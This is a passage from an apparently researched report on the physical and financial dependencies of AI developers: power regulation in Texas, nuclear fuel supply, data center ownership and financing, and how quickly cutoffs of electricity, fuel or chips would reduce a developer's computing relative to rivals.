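FERC has since moved from blocking co-location to writing rules for it. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to offer new kinds of service, including some for data centers that agree to limit how much they draw from the grid. On June 18, 2026, it told all six grid operators under its authority to show that their rules for large customers were adequate or change them, and gave them 60 days to respond. Interconnection.fyi's *Amazon Goes Nuclear in ERCOT, Virginia Weighs Overhaul to Transmission Funding* (2026) lists co-location among the five areas for reform.

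FERC has much less authority in Texas, most of which has its own grid. Mondaq's *Texas and ERCOT the structural advantage for data center power* explains that power sales there don't fall under the co-location rules for PJM or SPP, which runs the grid in parts of 14 central states. Amazon's direct connection at Comanche Peak therefore needs approval from the state's Public Utility Commission.

### Thirty minutes to give the power back

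A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, governs new data centers of 75 megawatts or more that connect directly to existing power plants. The grid operator, ERCOT, has up to 120 days to study each proposal. The state utility commission then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or set conditions. Under the commission's standard conditions, the data center must be able to stop drawing power within 30 minutes of an emergency order, and it receives no compensation for doing so.

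In the first contested case, Crusoe, the developer of Google's Goodnight campus, wanted to connect two data centers with a total demand of about 525 megawatts to a 265.5-megawatt wind farm. The first data center had already accepted the 30-minute rule. Crusoe argued that cutting off the second as well would remove twice as much demand as the wind farm could supply, and that sudden shutdowns could damage servers and destroy unfinished work.

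The commission rejected both arguments in July 2026. If only one data center stopped, the other would use the wind farm's output and none would reach the grid. ERCOT also worried that developers would pair huge data centers with tiny generators to escape emergency cuts. The commission treated the risk to the servers as one that Crusoe had accepted in exchange for a faster connection, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. ERCOT must give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". The conditions bind any future owner, and the commission will review them after three to five years.

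A site that takes a long time to shut down may get the order to do so earlier. For data centers that need 30 or 60 minutes to shut down, ERCOT (2025) planned to call on them before an energy emergency begins.

Amazon has offered to meet the 30-minute rule at Comanche Peak without shutting down its computers. The data center would never draw power from the grid. When ERCOT gave an order, Amazon would switch to its own backup generators, which could carry the full load. Vistra would then make the plant's whole output available to the grid. The application was still pending in late July. Construction Dive quotes Chris Talley, a co-founder of the data company GridTracker, who thinks direct connections in Texas now essentially require full backup but calls this an "untested assumption" until the commission decides Amazon's case.

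Amazon can afford backup generators. At the $1 million per megawatt that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate, 1,200 megawatts of generators would cost $1.2 billion. A site of that size could hold 0.8 to 1 gigawatt of IT capacity, and filling it with Nvidia racks would cost $28 to $35 billion. Backup would add about 4 percent to that cost. In an outage, Amazon would then mainly lose the fuel it burned, while a developer without backup would lose all its computing within half an hour.

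McGinnis Lochridge's *Regulatory considerations for large loads co-locating with natural gas generation* says the law's co-location rule exempts plants that the data center's parent company already majority-owned on January 1, 2025. Amazon therefore couldn't qualify by buying Comanche Peak now. The rule also applies only to plants that ERCOT had registered as stand-alone generators by September 1, 2025, according to the text on Counsel Stack's *Co-location of Large Load Customer with Existing Generation Resource*. A developer that builds a new gas plant for its data center avoids the rule, which gives it another reason to choose gas over an existing reactor.

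Texas can also delay data centers that want ordinary grid connections. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in ERCOT's queue, and ERCOT postponed the next stage of its connection studies. Projects that don't disclose their owners, finances and water use could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). White & Case considers the audit an information request that changes no policy. Burke, whose company already has Amazon as a customer, supported the pause and said he would like to see the queue "culled".

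### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Every commercial reactor in the United States needs the NRC's permission to operate, so a developer can't find a more lenient regulator by going to another state, as xAI did with its gas turbines. The NRC approves new designs, construction, power uprates, restarts and license extensions, and it can order an unsafe reactor to shut down.

The effect of a shutdown order would depend on how the power reaches the data center. At Susquehanna, Talen would lose the plant's output and Amazon would draw on the rest of the grid. At Comanche Peak, an order covering both reactors would leave Amazon's data center on its backup generators. An order covering only one might not affect the data center, since the other reactor would still produce about 1,200 megawatts. Avoiding the utility would make Amazon more dependent on Vistra and the NRC.

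The NRC has been approving projects faster. A May 2025 executive order required it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. For now the agency is more likely to help AI companies than hold them back, but a later government could slow the reviews again without passing a law. Comanche Peak is less exposed to such a slowdown than Crane, because the NRC has already approved its operation through 2053, according to the American Public Power Association.

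### Fuel and large components

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Most reactors need 3 to 5 percent, so centrifuges have to enrich the uranium first. Four companies do nearly all of this work: Russia's Rosatom, the European firm Urenco, France's Orano and China's CNNC. Rosatom has more than 40 percent of the world's capacity. The United States has one large commercial enrichment plant, which belongs to Urenco and can meet about a third of American demand.

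American law has banned imports of Russian enriched uranium since 2024, but the government can grant waivers until the end of 2027. The waivers will expire just as the Crane plant and Amazon's supply from Comanche Peak are due to start. Utilities have had several years to find other suppliers, so a higher price is more likely than a shortage. If a supplier refused to sell, it would also take a long time to affect reactors, since most refuel only every 18 to 24 months.

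Fuel is a much bigger problem for the new designs. Kairos, X-energy, TerraPower and Oklo all plan to use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains 5 to 20 percent uranium-235. Russia was the only commercial supplier when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and TerraPower then delayed its first reactor by at least two years. In the United States, Centrus has produced about 0.9 tonnes of HALEU a year.

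A 960-megawatt X-energy plant would need about 5.3 tonnes of uranium a year, almost six times Centrus's output. Each of its twelve reactors produces 200 megawatts of heat, or 73,000 megawatt-days in a year at full power. The design gets about 165,000 megawatt-days from each tonne of uranium, so each reactor uses roughly 0.44 tonnes a year. Other reactor companies want the same fuel, including Antares, which signed a multi-year contract with Centrus in September 2026.

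In January 2026 the US government awarded Centrus and General Matter $900 million each to expand HALEU production. New centrifuges take years to install. Until they are running, HALEU is probably the tightest supply constraint on Google's and Amazon's new reactors, and the US government has a lot of influence over who gets it.

Large reactors also need steel forgings that weigh hundreds of tonnes. Only a few companies can make them, including Japan Steel Works, South Korea's Doosan and some Chinese and Russian manufacturers. Small reactors need smaller parts, which more factories can produce, but X-energy has still turned to Doosan for its main forgings. Uprates and restarts avoid most of this problem because the reactor vessel is already in place. But they may need new transformers, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report waits of three to four years for the type that power plants use.

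### Nuclear power before the early 2030s

AI companies can expect about 1.5 gigawatts of additional nuclear capacity by the end of 2030 if every project is on time: 835 megawatts from Crane, 615 from Duane Arnold and 50 from Hermes 2. Some of Google's 890 megawatts of uprates might also arrive by then. American data centers already had 4.9 gigawatts of private gas plants running in autumn 2026 and another 15.8 gigawatts under construction. Gas plants include more spare capacity, but not nearly enough to account for the difference.

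The 1.5 gigawatts is also small compared with demand. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect American data centers to add 21 gigawatts in 2026, so four years of new nuclear supply would cover about 7 percent of that year's growth.

Contracts with running reactors at Susquehanna, Comanche Peak, Clinton and Meta's two Ohio plants cover about 6.4 gigawatts, more than four times the new supply. These contracts can help the buyers, especially if Texas lets Amazon connect directly at Comanche Peak, but other customers will need replacement power, much of it probably from gas.

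In the early 2030s, Vistra's uprates, the rest of Google's and the first four reactors at Cascade could bring the total added capacity to about 3 gigawatts. The uprates are the most certain part, since they use reactors that already work. Cascade needs a new design, a new fuel supply and a construction schedule that nobody has tested in the United States, so a delay of several years wouldn't be surprising.

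Nuclear power could matter much more by the late 2030s if X-energy and Kairos can each build their own reactor design repeatedly and HALEU fuel becomes plentiful. An AI company that wants its own power before 2032 has little choice but to get most of it from gas.

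## Who owns and finances the data centers

Google, Amazon and Microsoft own many of the data centers they use and lease others. xAI builds its own, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. A company can lose a data center by falling behind on the rent or, if it owns the building, on a loan. Landlords and lenders may therefore have influence over an AI company even if it designs its own chips and has its own power supply.

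| Developer | Who provides the buildings | Who puts up most of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Amazon, Microsoft | Themselves and landlords | Themselves, landlords and lenders |
| xAI | SpaceX, its parent | SpaceX, partly with income from rival AI companies |
| OpenAI | Oracle, Microsoft and developers such as Crusoe and Vantage | Those companies and their lenders |
| Anthropic | Cloud companies, SpaceX, and developers that lease to Fluidstack | Those companies and their lenders, with guarantees from Google and Broadcom |

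### Owners and tenants

Even the companies that own the most data centers now rent many of their new ones. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg tally reported in IT Home's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Lease payments made up $1.3 trillion of this, or about 40 percent, and other purchases $1.9 trillion. The tally leaves out leases already running and includes some unrelated spending, so the 40 percent is not the share of data centers they rent. Nearly half of Meta's $800 billion in commitments is for data center leases that haven't started, some of which last 30 years.

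SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on its AI business in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). That is more than the $12.7 billion it spent in all of 2025. xAI shares the two Colossus sites with Anthropic, whose contract covers capacity at both, including the one where xAI was training Grok 5, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026).

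OpenAI has published no financial filings, so its suppliers' disclosures are the best evidence. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730 billion of OpenAI computing contracts. Oracle has about 41 percent of that and Microsoft about 34 percent.

Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Some of these leases are part of Anthropic Direct, a program in which Anthropic leases the chips itself and partners run them in dedicated buildings. Forlini reports that the program is meant to make Anthropic less dependent on cloud companies that compete with it.

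### Who could halt OpenAI's Abilene campus?

OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, was the first site of Stargate, its data center program. At least five other companies have a part in it:

| Role | Company | Usual grounds for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Lancium | Unpaid ground rent |
| Builder and owner of the buildings | Crusoe, with the investment firm Blue Owl | Unpaid rent from Oracle |
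| Main lender | JPMorgan | A missed payment or a broken loan condition |
| Tenant and cloud operator | Oracle | Unpaid bills from OpenAI, or a breach of the terms of use |
| Power supplier | The Texas grid and Crusoe's gas plant | Unpaid bills, or an emergency on the grid |
| User | OpenAI | Late or faulty delivery |

The contracts are private, so the right-hand column lists the grounds for cancellation that such contracts normally contain. AIStockWire finds no disclosed cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contract value.

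Each company can act only against those it has a contract with. To cut off OpenAI's computing, JPMorgan would have to wait for the owners of the buildings to default and then take over the buildings. Even then, it would probably want to keep Oracle as the tenant, because an AI data center is worth much less without one. Lenders often promise a large tenant in advance that they will honor its lease if they take over the building.

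Lenders have more influence during construction, when they can withhold the next payment. JPMorgan had committed most of the debt for Abilene by mid-2025, so lenders there have probably lost much of that influence.

Oracle could stop OpenAI most directly because it runs the computers. Doing so would also hurt Oracle badly, since it signed a 15-year lease and would owe Crusoe rent whether or not OpenAI paid. AIStockWire attributes all of Oracle's roughly $300 billion of AI computing contracts to OpenAI. Oracle already spends more cash than it takes in and doesn't expect that to change until 2028. It plans to ask suppliers for credit and customers for advance payment, which makes OpenAI even more important to it.

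Most of these grounds concern money, and none would clearly let a company stop OpenAI because the company thought a new model was dangerous. The terms of use come closest, since cloud companies often forbid illegal or harmful activity, but Oracle would have to show that OpenAI had broken those terms.

### Google's guarantee at Lake Mariner

Lake Mariner, a campus in New York State, will provide 378 megawatts of IT capacity for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how the campus is financed. The developer, TeraWulf, set up project companies that borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75 percent interest to construct and own the buildings. Fluidstack rents them for ten years, with options for ten more, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack.

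Investors lent the money before the buildings were ready, so they needed assurance that Fluidstack, the tenant, would pay the rent. Google provided some of that assurance. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or end the lease with a payment that goes toward the debt. In return, Google got the right to acquire shares in TeraWulf.

If Google took over the lease, Anthropic would depend on a competitor for a site that was supposed to make it more independent. Google has no such control over the site as long as Fluidstack pays the rent. But lenders may want a similar guarantee from Google for the next site, and Google could refuse.

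Outsiders can rarely trace these relationships through company filings. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investment newsletter, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, but both sides named each other in only four. A government that wanted to influence Anthropic through a lender or landlord might first have to identify that lender or landlord.

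### Why owning more takes more capital

A developer that rents a gigawatt of AI computers pays roughly $10 to $12 billion a year. To buy them, it would need about $35 billion for Nvidia racks and $5 billion for a gas plant. It would also need a building, and Epoch AI found that Lake Mariner and four other projects for Anthropic borrowed $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts, or about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. The total is about $50 billion, or four to five years' rent, and the developer would need most of it before the computers produced any revenue. Custom chips could reduce the cost of the racks, which is the largest part, but a chip factory such as Terafab would add to the total.

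Vertical integration replaces some of a developer's dependence on suppliers with dependence on investors. A developer that buys its own computers no longer risks a cloud provider keeping computing capacity for itself. But it needs more money upfront, and if it borrows, it has to keep earning enough to repay the loan.

Leasing spreads the cost, but the developer still needs steady revenue. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's power and data center agreements last 20 years and that Anthropic must pay even for computing it doesn't use. It must also cover fuel costs, without a cap. Its chip leases from Broadcom last only five years, so it could still be paying for a site's power after replacing the chips three times.

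Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promise. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that they can leave at any time. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion under its commitments in the year after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. Revenue therefore has to keep growing to cover those payments, even without counting salaries.

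These debts also make it more expensive for a developer to slow down. If it delayed a model because of safety concerns, it would still owe rent on the computers, and its lenders would want it to release something that customers would pay for. Lenders can therefore put pressure on an AI company, but mostly to earn more. Investors would have to give up revenue to restrain a reckless developer, so they would need a reason to do it. A lawsuit or a serious accident might convince them, because it could threaten their repayment.

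### When the supplier is also the lender

Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs to Anthropic, also helps Anthropic pay for them in two ways.

The first is a guarantee by Broadcom of debt that finances chips for Anthropic. Epoch AI describes a company, created for this transaction, that is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Investors release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the debt, and its losses are reportedly capped at $29 billion. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it then covers what the lenders it guaranteed are still owed.

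Most of the protected debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5 percent. On the $24 billion at the lower rate, the difference is $660 million a year. Broadcom's guarantee is probably worth less than that, because the unprotected lenders are also repaid last. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter, so it could afford the higher rate, but it might not have found enough lenders willing to take the risk.

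Broadcom will provide Anthropic with $42 billion of credit by accepting notes in place of rent for chips. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9 percent interest if issued in normal conditions and 13 percent if issued while Anthropic is in breach. With compounding, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow over five years to $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one.

Broadcom has the most leverage before it extends the credit, when it can still refuse or set conditions. Afterwards it has a reason to keep Anthropic in business, because a default could cost it tens of billions of dollars. Broadcom could still demand better terms if Anthropic were slightly short of money, but it might have to offer more help to protect what it was already owed if Anthropic were close to collapse.

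Amazon keeps more of its leverage over Anthropic by paying in stages. In April 2026 it agreed to invest up to $25 billion more, but InterCapital reports that Amazon paid only $5 billion upfront and the rest depends on milestones. Some milestones concern computing capacity, though Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out the exact amounts in its filing. Amazon can therefore reward Anthropic for using more of its data centers.

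Nvidia's investments in its customers differ from loans because a shareholder can't demand repayment. Its investment in OpenAI probably adds little to the influence it already has as a chip supplier. It has more influence over the smaller cloud companies it invests in, which need its money as well as its chips.

### Are rich companies harder to pressure?

A company with large profits from other businesses should be harder to pressure than a start-up that must raise money every year. Alphabet could find another lender if one refused it, or build more slowly using its advertising income. Several of Anthropic's projects, by contrast, needed a guarantee from Google or Broadcom to borrow cheaply.

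This advantage has shrunk. Alphabet's commitments were $902 billion in July, according to 华尔街见闻's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元*. By October they had risen to more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, which means their investments cost more than their operations bring in. They have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to cover the difference. They could still cut back, but each long contract they sign leaves them less room to do so.

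Meanwhile, the richest start-ups have become harder for investors to pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. It then raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The total of more than $200 billion would cover about three years of computing payments at the rate Anthropic expects for the coming year, so no single investor could stop it soon by refusing to put in more.

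The companies that build for Anthropic are more vulnerable to financial pressure. Anthropic's commitments total about $895 billion, of which $214 billion depends on conditions that may not be met or on contracts that can still be terminated. Lambda, for example, has to secure a lease on a building, and Nscale has to make its best efforts to find financing. Nearly all of these payments are due after September 2027. If lenders became unwilling to finance AI projects, Anthropic might not get the data centers it had ordered, even if it had plenty of cash.

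It's unclear how likely Anthropic's providers are to lose their financing. Epoch AI concluded in August that financing probably won't be the limit on AI computing in the near term, since investors lent nearly $50 billion for a program that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. In October Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that earn nothing outside AI data centers. Musk's company competes with those firms, so his claim needs some caution. Anthropic has added a warning about the risk to its prospectus.

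Large cash flows help mainly because they let Google or Amazon finish a project when its original backers withdraw. They protect a company from lenders much better than from a chip shortage or a government order.

### Founders' votes and investors' money

Outside shareholders have little say at Anthropic or xAI. Mowshowitz concludes that a special share will let Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely. With the employees' support, the founders can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body meant to keep the company to its mission. The trust would take over only after enough founders had left.

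xAI's parent, SpaceX, has two classes of shares. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 8.2 billion Class A shares and 5.3 billion Class B shares in October. If each Class B share carries ten votes, a common arrangement at founder-led American companies, that class has about 87 percent of the votes. Musk could then ignore shareholders who disliked his plans for xAI.

Musk's voting control doesn't oblige anyone to provide the large sums he needs. In 2025 Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, earned $7.2 billion before interest, taxes and depreciation, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). That would have covered little more than half of the AI division's capital spending. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, but the AI division would spend that much in under 14 months at its third-quarter pace.

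Computing leases have helped fill the gap. They also helped push SpaceX's AI revenue past Starlink's, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion in the third quarter. If all of that was for computing, it made up about two-thirds of the AI division's $7.56 billion in revenue.

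Anthropic may have more financial influence over xAI than any of SpaceX's ordinary shareholders. Its two contracts with SpaceX will be worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, or $37 billion a year. Either side can give 90 days' notice to end the first contract from January 2027 and the second from March. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop these contracts before any others, because short-term computing costs it more. If that happens, SpaceX could use the chips for Grok but would need another way to pay for the next data center.

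## How soon a supply cutoff would be felt

Anthropic would get 90 days' notice before losing the GPUs it rents from SpaceX. A utility that disconnected a data center could stop its computers within seconds. If ASML stopped selling machines to TSMC, an AI developer might not notice for years.

How soon a cutoff would be felt depends mostly on whether the data center uses up the input. Electricity and gas have to keep arriving because a data center consumes them as it runs. Chips and engines keep working after deliveries stop, so their makers can withhold only new units, repairs and updates. Reactor fuel is in between, since a reactor burns it continuously but receives it in large batches.

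A refusal to supply is a stronger threat if it takes effect quickly, but that speed also gives the developer a reason to install backup. If it takes effect slowly, the developer has time to find another supplier, negotiate or sue.

| Input | How soon computing would fall | Main substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power | Seconds without backup, a few days with diesel | On-site generators, other campuses |
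| Pipeline gas | About an hour, or days to weeks with a large storage tank | Stored or trucked fuel, a grid connection |
| Reactor fuel | Up to 18 to 24 months | Other fuel suppliers, the grid |
| Rented computers | At once, or after the notice period | Other cloud companies, if they have room |
| New chips | Years for the installed fleet, months for its rank among rivals | Other chip designers, mostly through TSMC |
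| Engine parts | Months for routine parts, about 2.5 years for overhauls | Spare engines, independent repair firms |
| Server parts | Months, and gradually | Stored parts, parts from dead machines |
| Software and support | Months, but sooner for new chips | The developer's own engineers |

### Electricity and gas

Most data centers have batteries that power the computers for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and the generators often have enough fuel for a day or two. Some new sites have less protection. Holbrook and colleagues report that the GPUs at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta have neither battery backup nor on-site generators, because Microsoft expects the local supply to be available 99.99 percent of the time. That would mean less than an hour of outages a year. They also see a clear trend towards less backup in the designs of the large AI companies.

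This makes sense for ordinary faults, which are short, but it does not protect the site from a utility that disconnects it on purpose.

A private gas plant replaces that risk with a similar one. Engines and simple turbines burn about 9,000 British thermal units (Btu) of gas per kilowatt-hour. A one-gigawatt plant produces 24 million kilowatt-hours a day, so it needs 216 billion Btu, or roughly 200 million cubic feet of gas at about 1,040 Btu per cubic foot. The gas contract for the Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas implies the same rate, with 150 million cubic feet a day for about 750 megawatts. A combined-cycle plant would need about a third less gas.

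The gas left in the pipe wouldn't last long. A 16-inch pipe 30 miles long, at ordinary pipeline pressure, holds about an hour's usable supply for a one-gigawatt plant. Holbrook and colleagues list stored liquefied natural gas (LNG) and engines that can also burn a second fuel as ways to survive a longer interruption. With typical sizes for trucks and tanks, a one-gigawatt plant would need:

| Backup | Amount for one gigawatt |
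|---|---|
| Compressed gas by truck | About 520 loads a day, one every three minutes |
| LNG by truck | About 250 loads a day |
| Diesel by truck, for engines that can burn it | About 185 loads a day |
| LNG tank holding 1 billion cubic feet | Lasts about 5 days |
| LNG tank as large as those at export terminals | Lasts about 17 days |

Trucks can deliver enough gas to start a campus but not to run a large one, since fifty loads of compressed gas a day would support only about 100 megawatts. A tank could keep a campus running while a broken pipe or compressor is repaired, but it would run out long before a serious dispute ended. OpenAI's Stargate Frontier campus, with 1.4 gigawatts of computers plus cooling, would empty the same tanks about twice as fast.

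A developer could stretch its reserve by shutting down most of the computers. At a tenth of full load, the smaller tank would last about seven weeks. The remaining computers could keep some services running for customers, but could not train a frontier model.

### Reactor fuel

Most American reactors refuel every 18 to 24 months and replace about a third of the fuel each time. If a supplier stopped deliveries at a random moment, the next refueling would be nine to twelve months away on average. The cutoff would usually take longer than that to affect a reactor, because new fuel arrives before the refueling shutdown, and a reactor can run for some weeks past its planned shutdown date at gradually falling power.

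The small reactors from X-energy and Kairos, by contrast, use fuel pebbles that operators add while the reactor is running, so the delay before a cutoff is felt would depend on how many pebbles the plant keeps in store. With either type of reactor, a data center that buys the power over the public grid wouldn't lose power.

### How fast do installed chips fail?

If a fraction *d* of a developer's chips fails permanently each year, (1 − *d*)^*t* of the fleet remains after *t* years. Estimating *d* is hard because operators publish how often training stops but rarely how many chips they throw away.

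The most quoted GPU failure rate is 9 percent a year, which Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* attributes to a Meta study of its Llama model. The figure probably comes from the Llama 3 training run, for which Lockwood lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory during 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs. At that rate, 9 percent of the GPUs would cause an interruption in a year, but many of them would work again afterwards.

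Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) shows how large the difference can be. Lablup, which makes software for running AI clusters, studied 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs for 55 days and recorded ten faults with an Nvidia error code, equivalent to 13 faults per 100 GPUs a year. Nvidia's instructions for all ten were to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server, so possibly none of the GPUs was permanently lost. Three of the cluster's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job.

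The share of faults that a simple restart can fix varies widely. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Leto*, cite 22.7 percent across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. The remaining faults needed a reset, a repair or a replacement, and only a replacement means a permanent loss.

More recent data from Meta suggest a rate below 9 percent. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The GPUs and their memory caused about 32 percent of these interruptions. With the usual eight GPUs per server, such faults would affect about 3.3 percent of GPUs a year.

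As an estimate of permanent losses, this figure could be too high or too low. It includes faults that a reboot would fix, but leaves out GPUs that Meta had already removed for malfunctioning. The team also expects a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, which is nearly three times as many failures per server. If GPUs caused the same share of those failures, the rate would return to about 9 percent.

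A cutoff would also make some repairable faults permanent. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. At the lower rate, an operator that couldn't get half of its failures repaired would lose about 11 percent of its hardware in a year.

Much higher estimates rest on weaker evidence. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI, uses a loss of 30 percent a year because GPUs in the Titan supercomputer lasted an average of 2.8 years. But Titan was unusual. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* describes three rounds of rework on its GPU assemblies and circuit boards, and finds that reliability depended on cooling. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* reports that over 95 percent of the GPUs in the best-cooled part of the machine survived three years, which is a loss of less than 2 percent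 a year.

Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the chips' useful life at one to three years, based partly on a claim by an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke traces the architect's claim to an anonymous investor's post and doubts it. Google has said that some of its TPUs were still in full use after eight years. Amazon's cloud chief said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

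Some short estimates of chip lifespan also measure when replacing a chip becomes economical, not when it breaks. A developer that couldn't buy new chips would keep its old ones much longer. For now, the best estimate seems to be a loss of around 3 percent a year, and a cautious estimate is 9 percent.

### The frozen fleet and its rivals

Rivals' growth would hurt a developer without new chips far more than failures would. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If rivals keep growing at that rate, the developer's computing relative to theirs is ((1 − *d*) / 2.6)^*t* of what it was at the start:

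| Chips lost each year | Fleet left after 1 year | Fleet left after 3 years | Relative to rivals after 1 year | Relative to rivals after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 38% | 6% |
| 3% | 97% | 91% | 37% | 5% |
| 9% | 91% | 75% | 35% | 4% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 27% | 2% |

Even if no chips failed, the developer would lose more than 60 percent of its relative position in the first year. With chip losses of 3 percent, its relative position would halve about every eight months.

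OpenAI probably had the most computing power of the five leading developers at the end of 2025. Epoch AI put it at about 1.74 million H100 equivalents, compared with 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million for xAI. If OpenAI's deliveries had stopped then, and it had lost 3 percent of its chips a year while each of the others grew 2.6-fold a year, Google DeepMind would have passed it after about five weeks, Anthropic after less than five months, Meta after about seven months and xAI after about 13 months. The estimates have wide margins, especially for Google, so the order could differ, but the leader would still become the smallest of the five in roughly a year.

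The rate of 2.6 may be too low for these companies. OpenAI's own computing quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If its rivals grew that fast while a cutoff kept OpenAI from growing, its computing relative to theirs would fall to about a quarter of its starting level after one year and 6 percent after two. New chips also improve in memory and in the links between chips, which a count of calculations misses. Using a measure that includes both, Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year.

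OpenAI could slow its decline by moving chips from serving users to research. It split its computing roughly evenly between the two in 2025, so turning away all its users would roughly double its research computing. That would match about nine months of growth at its rivals but end most of the company's revenue.

### Could better algorithms make up for missing chips?

Better algorithms would let a developer do more with the chips it has. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware explains little of this. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that a dollar spent on chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance each year. At the low end of the range, dividing 9 by 1.5 leaves a factor of six for everything else, including smaller models, better software and lower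 profit margins, so the gain from algorithms alone is probably less than sixfold there.

If efficiency gains let a developer do four times as much work per chip after a year at the same level of performance, one that lost 3 percent of its chips could still do almost four times as much work as before. At that rate, a chip cutoff would not stop a dangerous project from improving, which should worry anyone who hoped it would.

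The developer would still fall behind, because its rivals would also have better algorithms. If everyone's algorithms improved fourfold, rivals could do about ten times as much work as before, and the gap would be the same as with no algorithmic progress. To keep its position, the developer would have to improve its algorithms about 2.7 times as much as its rivals did every year. That seems very hard to sustain, because researchers publish many of their ideas and finding new ones also takes computing. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs.

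The best objection is that AI now does a growing share of research. A developer with much better AI researchers than its rivals might find enough improvements to stay ahead for a while. But those AI researchers also run on chips, which the developer would have to divert from serving customers or from training.

Having much less computing power doesn't necessarily put a developer years behind, though. China's AI companies can't freely buy the best American chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2. A developer that started level with its rivals and got no more chips would take about 2.7 years to fall to 7 percent of their capacity. Yet the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that trailed the frontier in cyber skills by only six to seven months, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026)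 found in June that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind overall.

Z.ai may have used computers outside China, and it could learn from what the leaders had done. A former leader without new chips could learn from others in the same way. A cutoff would therefore most likely turn a leading developer into a follower, some months behind and able to serve far fewer users.

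### Stockpiles

A developer could prepare for a cutoff by storing chips. To sustain 2.6-fold annual growth without deliveries, it would need a reserve 1.6 times the size of its installed fleet for one year, or almost six times for two years. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so a one-year reserve would have been about 3 gigawatts of racks. At $35 billion per gigawatt, that would cost around $105 billion, twice what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. Newer chips do more per watt, so the real cost might be somewhat lower.

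The stored chips would also lose about a third of their value in a year, because the same money would then buy about 1.5 times as much performance. The American security think tank CNAS (2026) finds that chip production is becoming the tightest limit on AI computing, ahead of electricity. With chips this scarce, few developers would store them and give up the revenue from selling access immediately.

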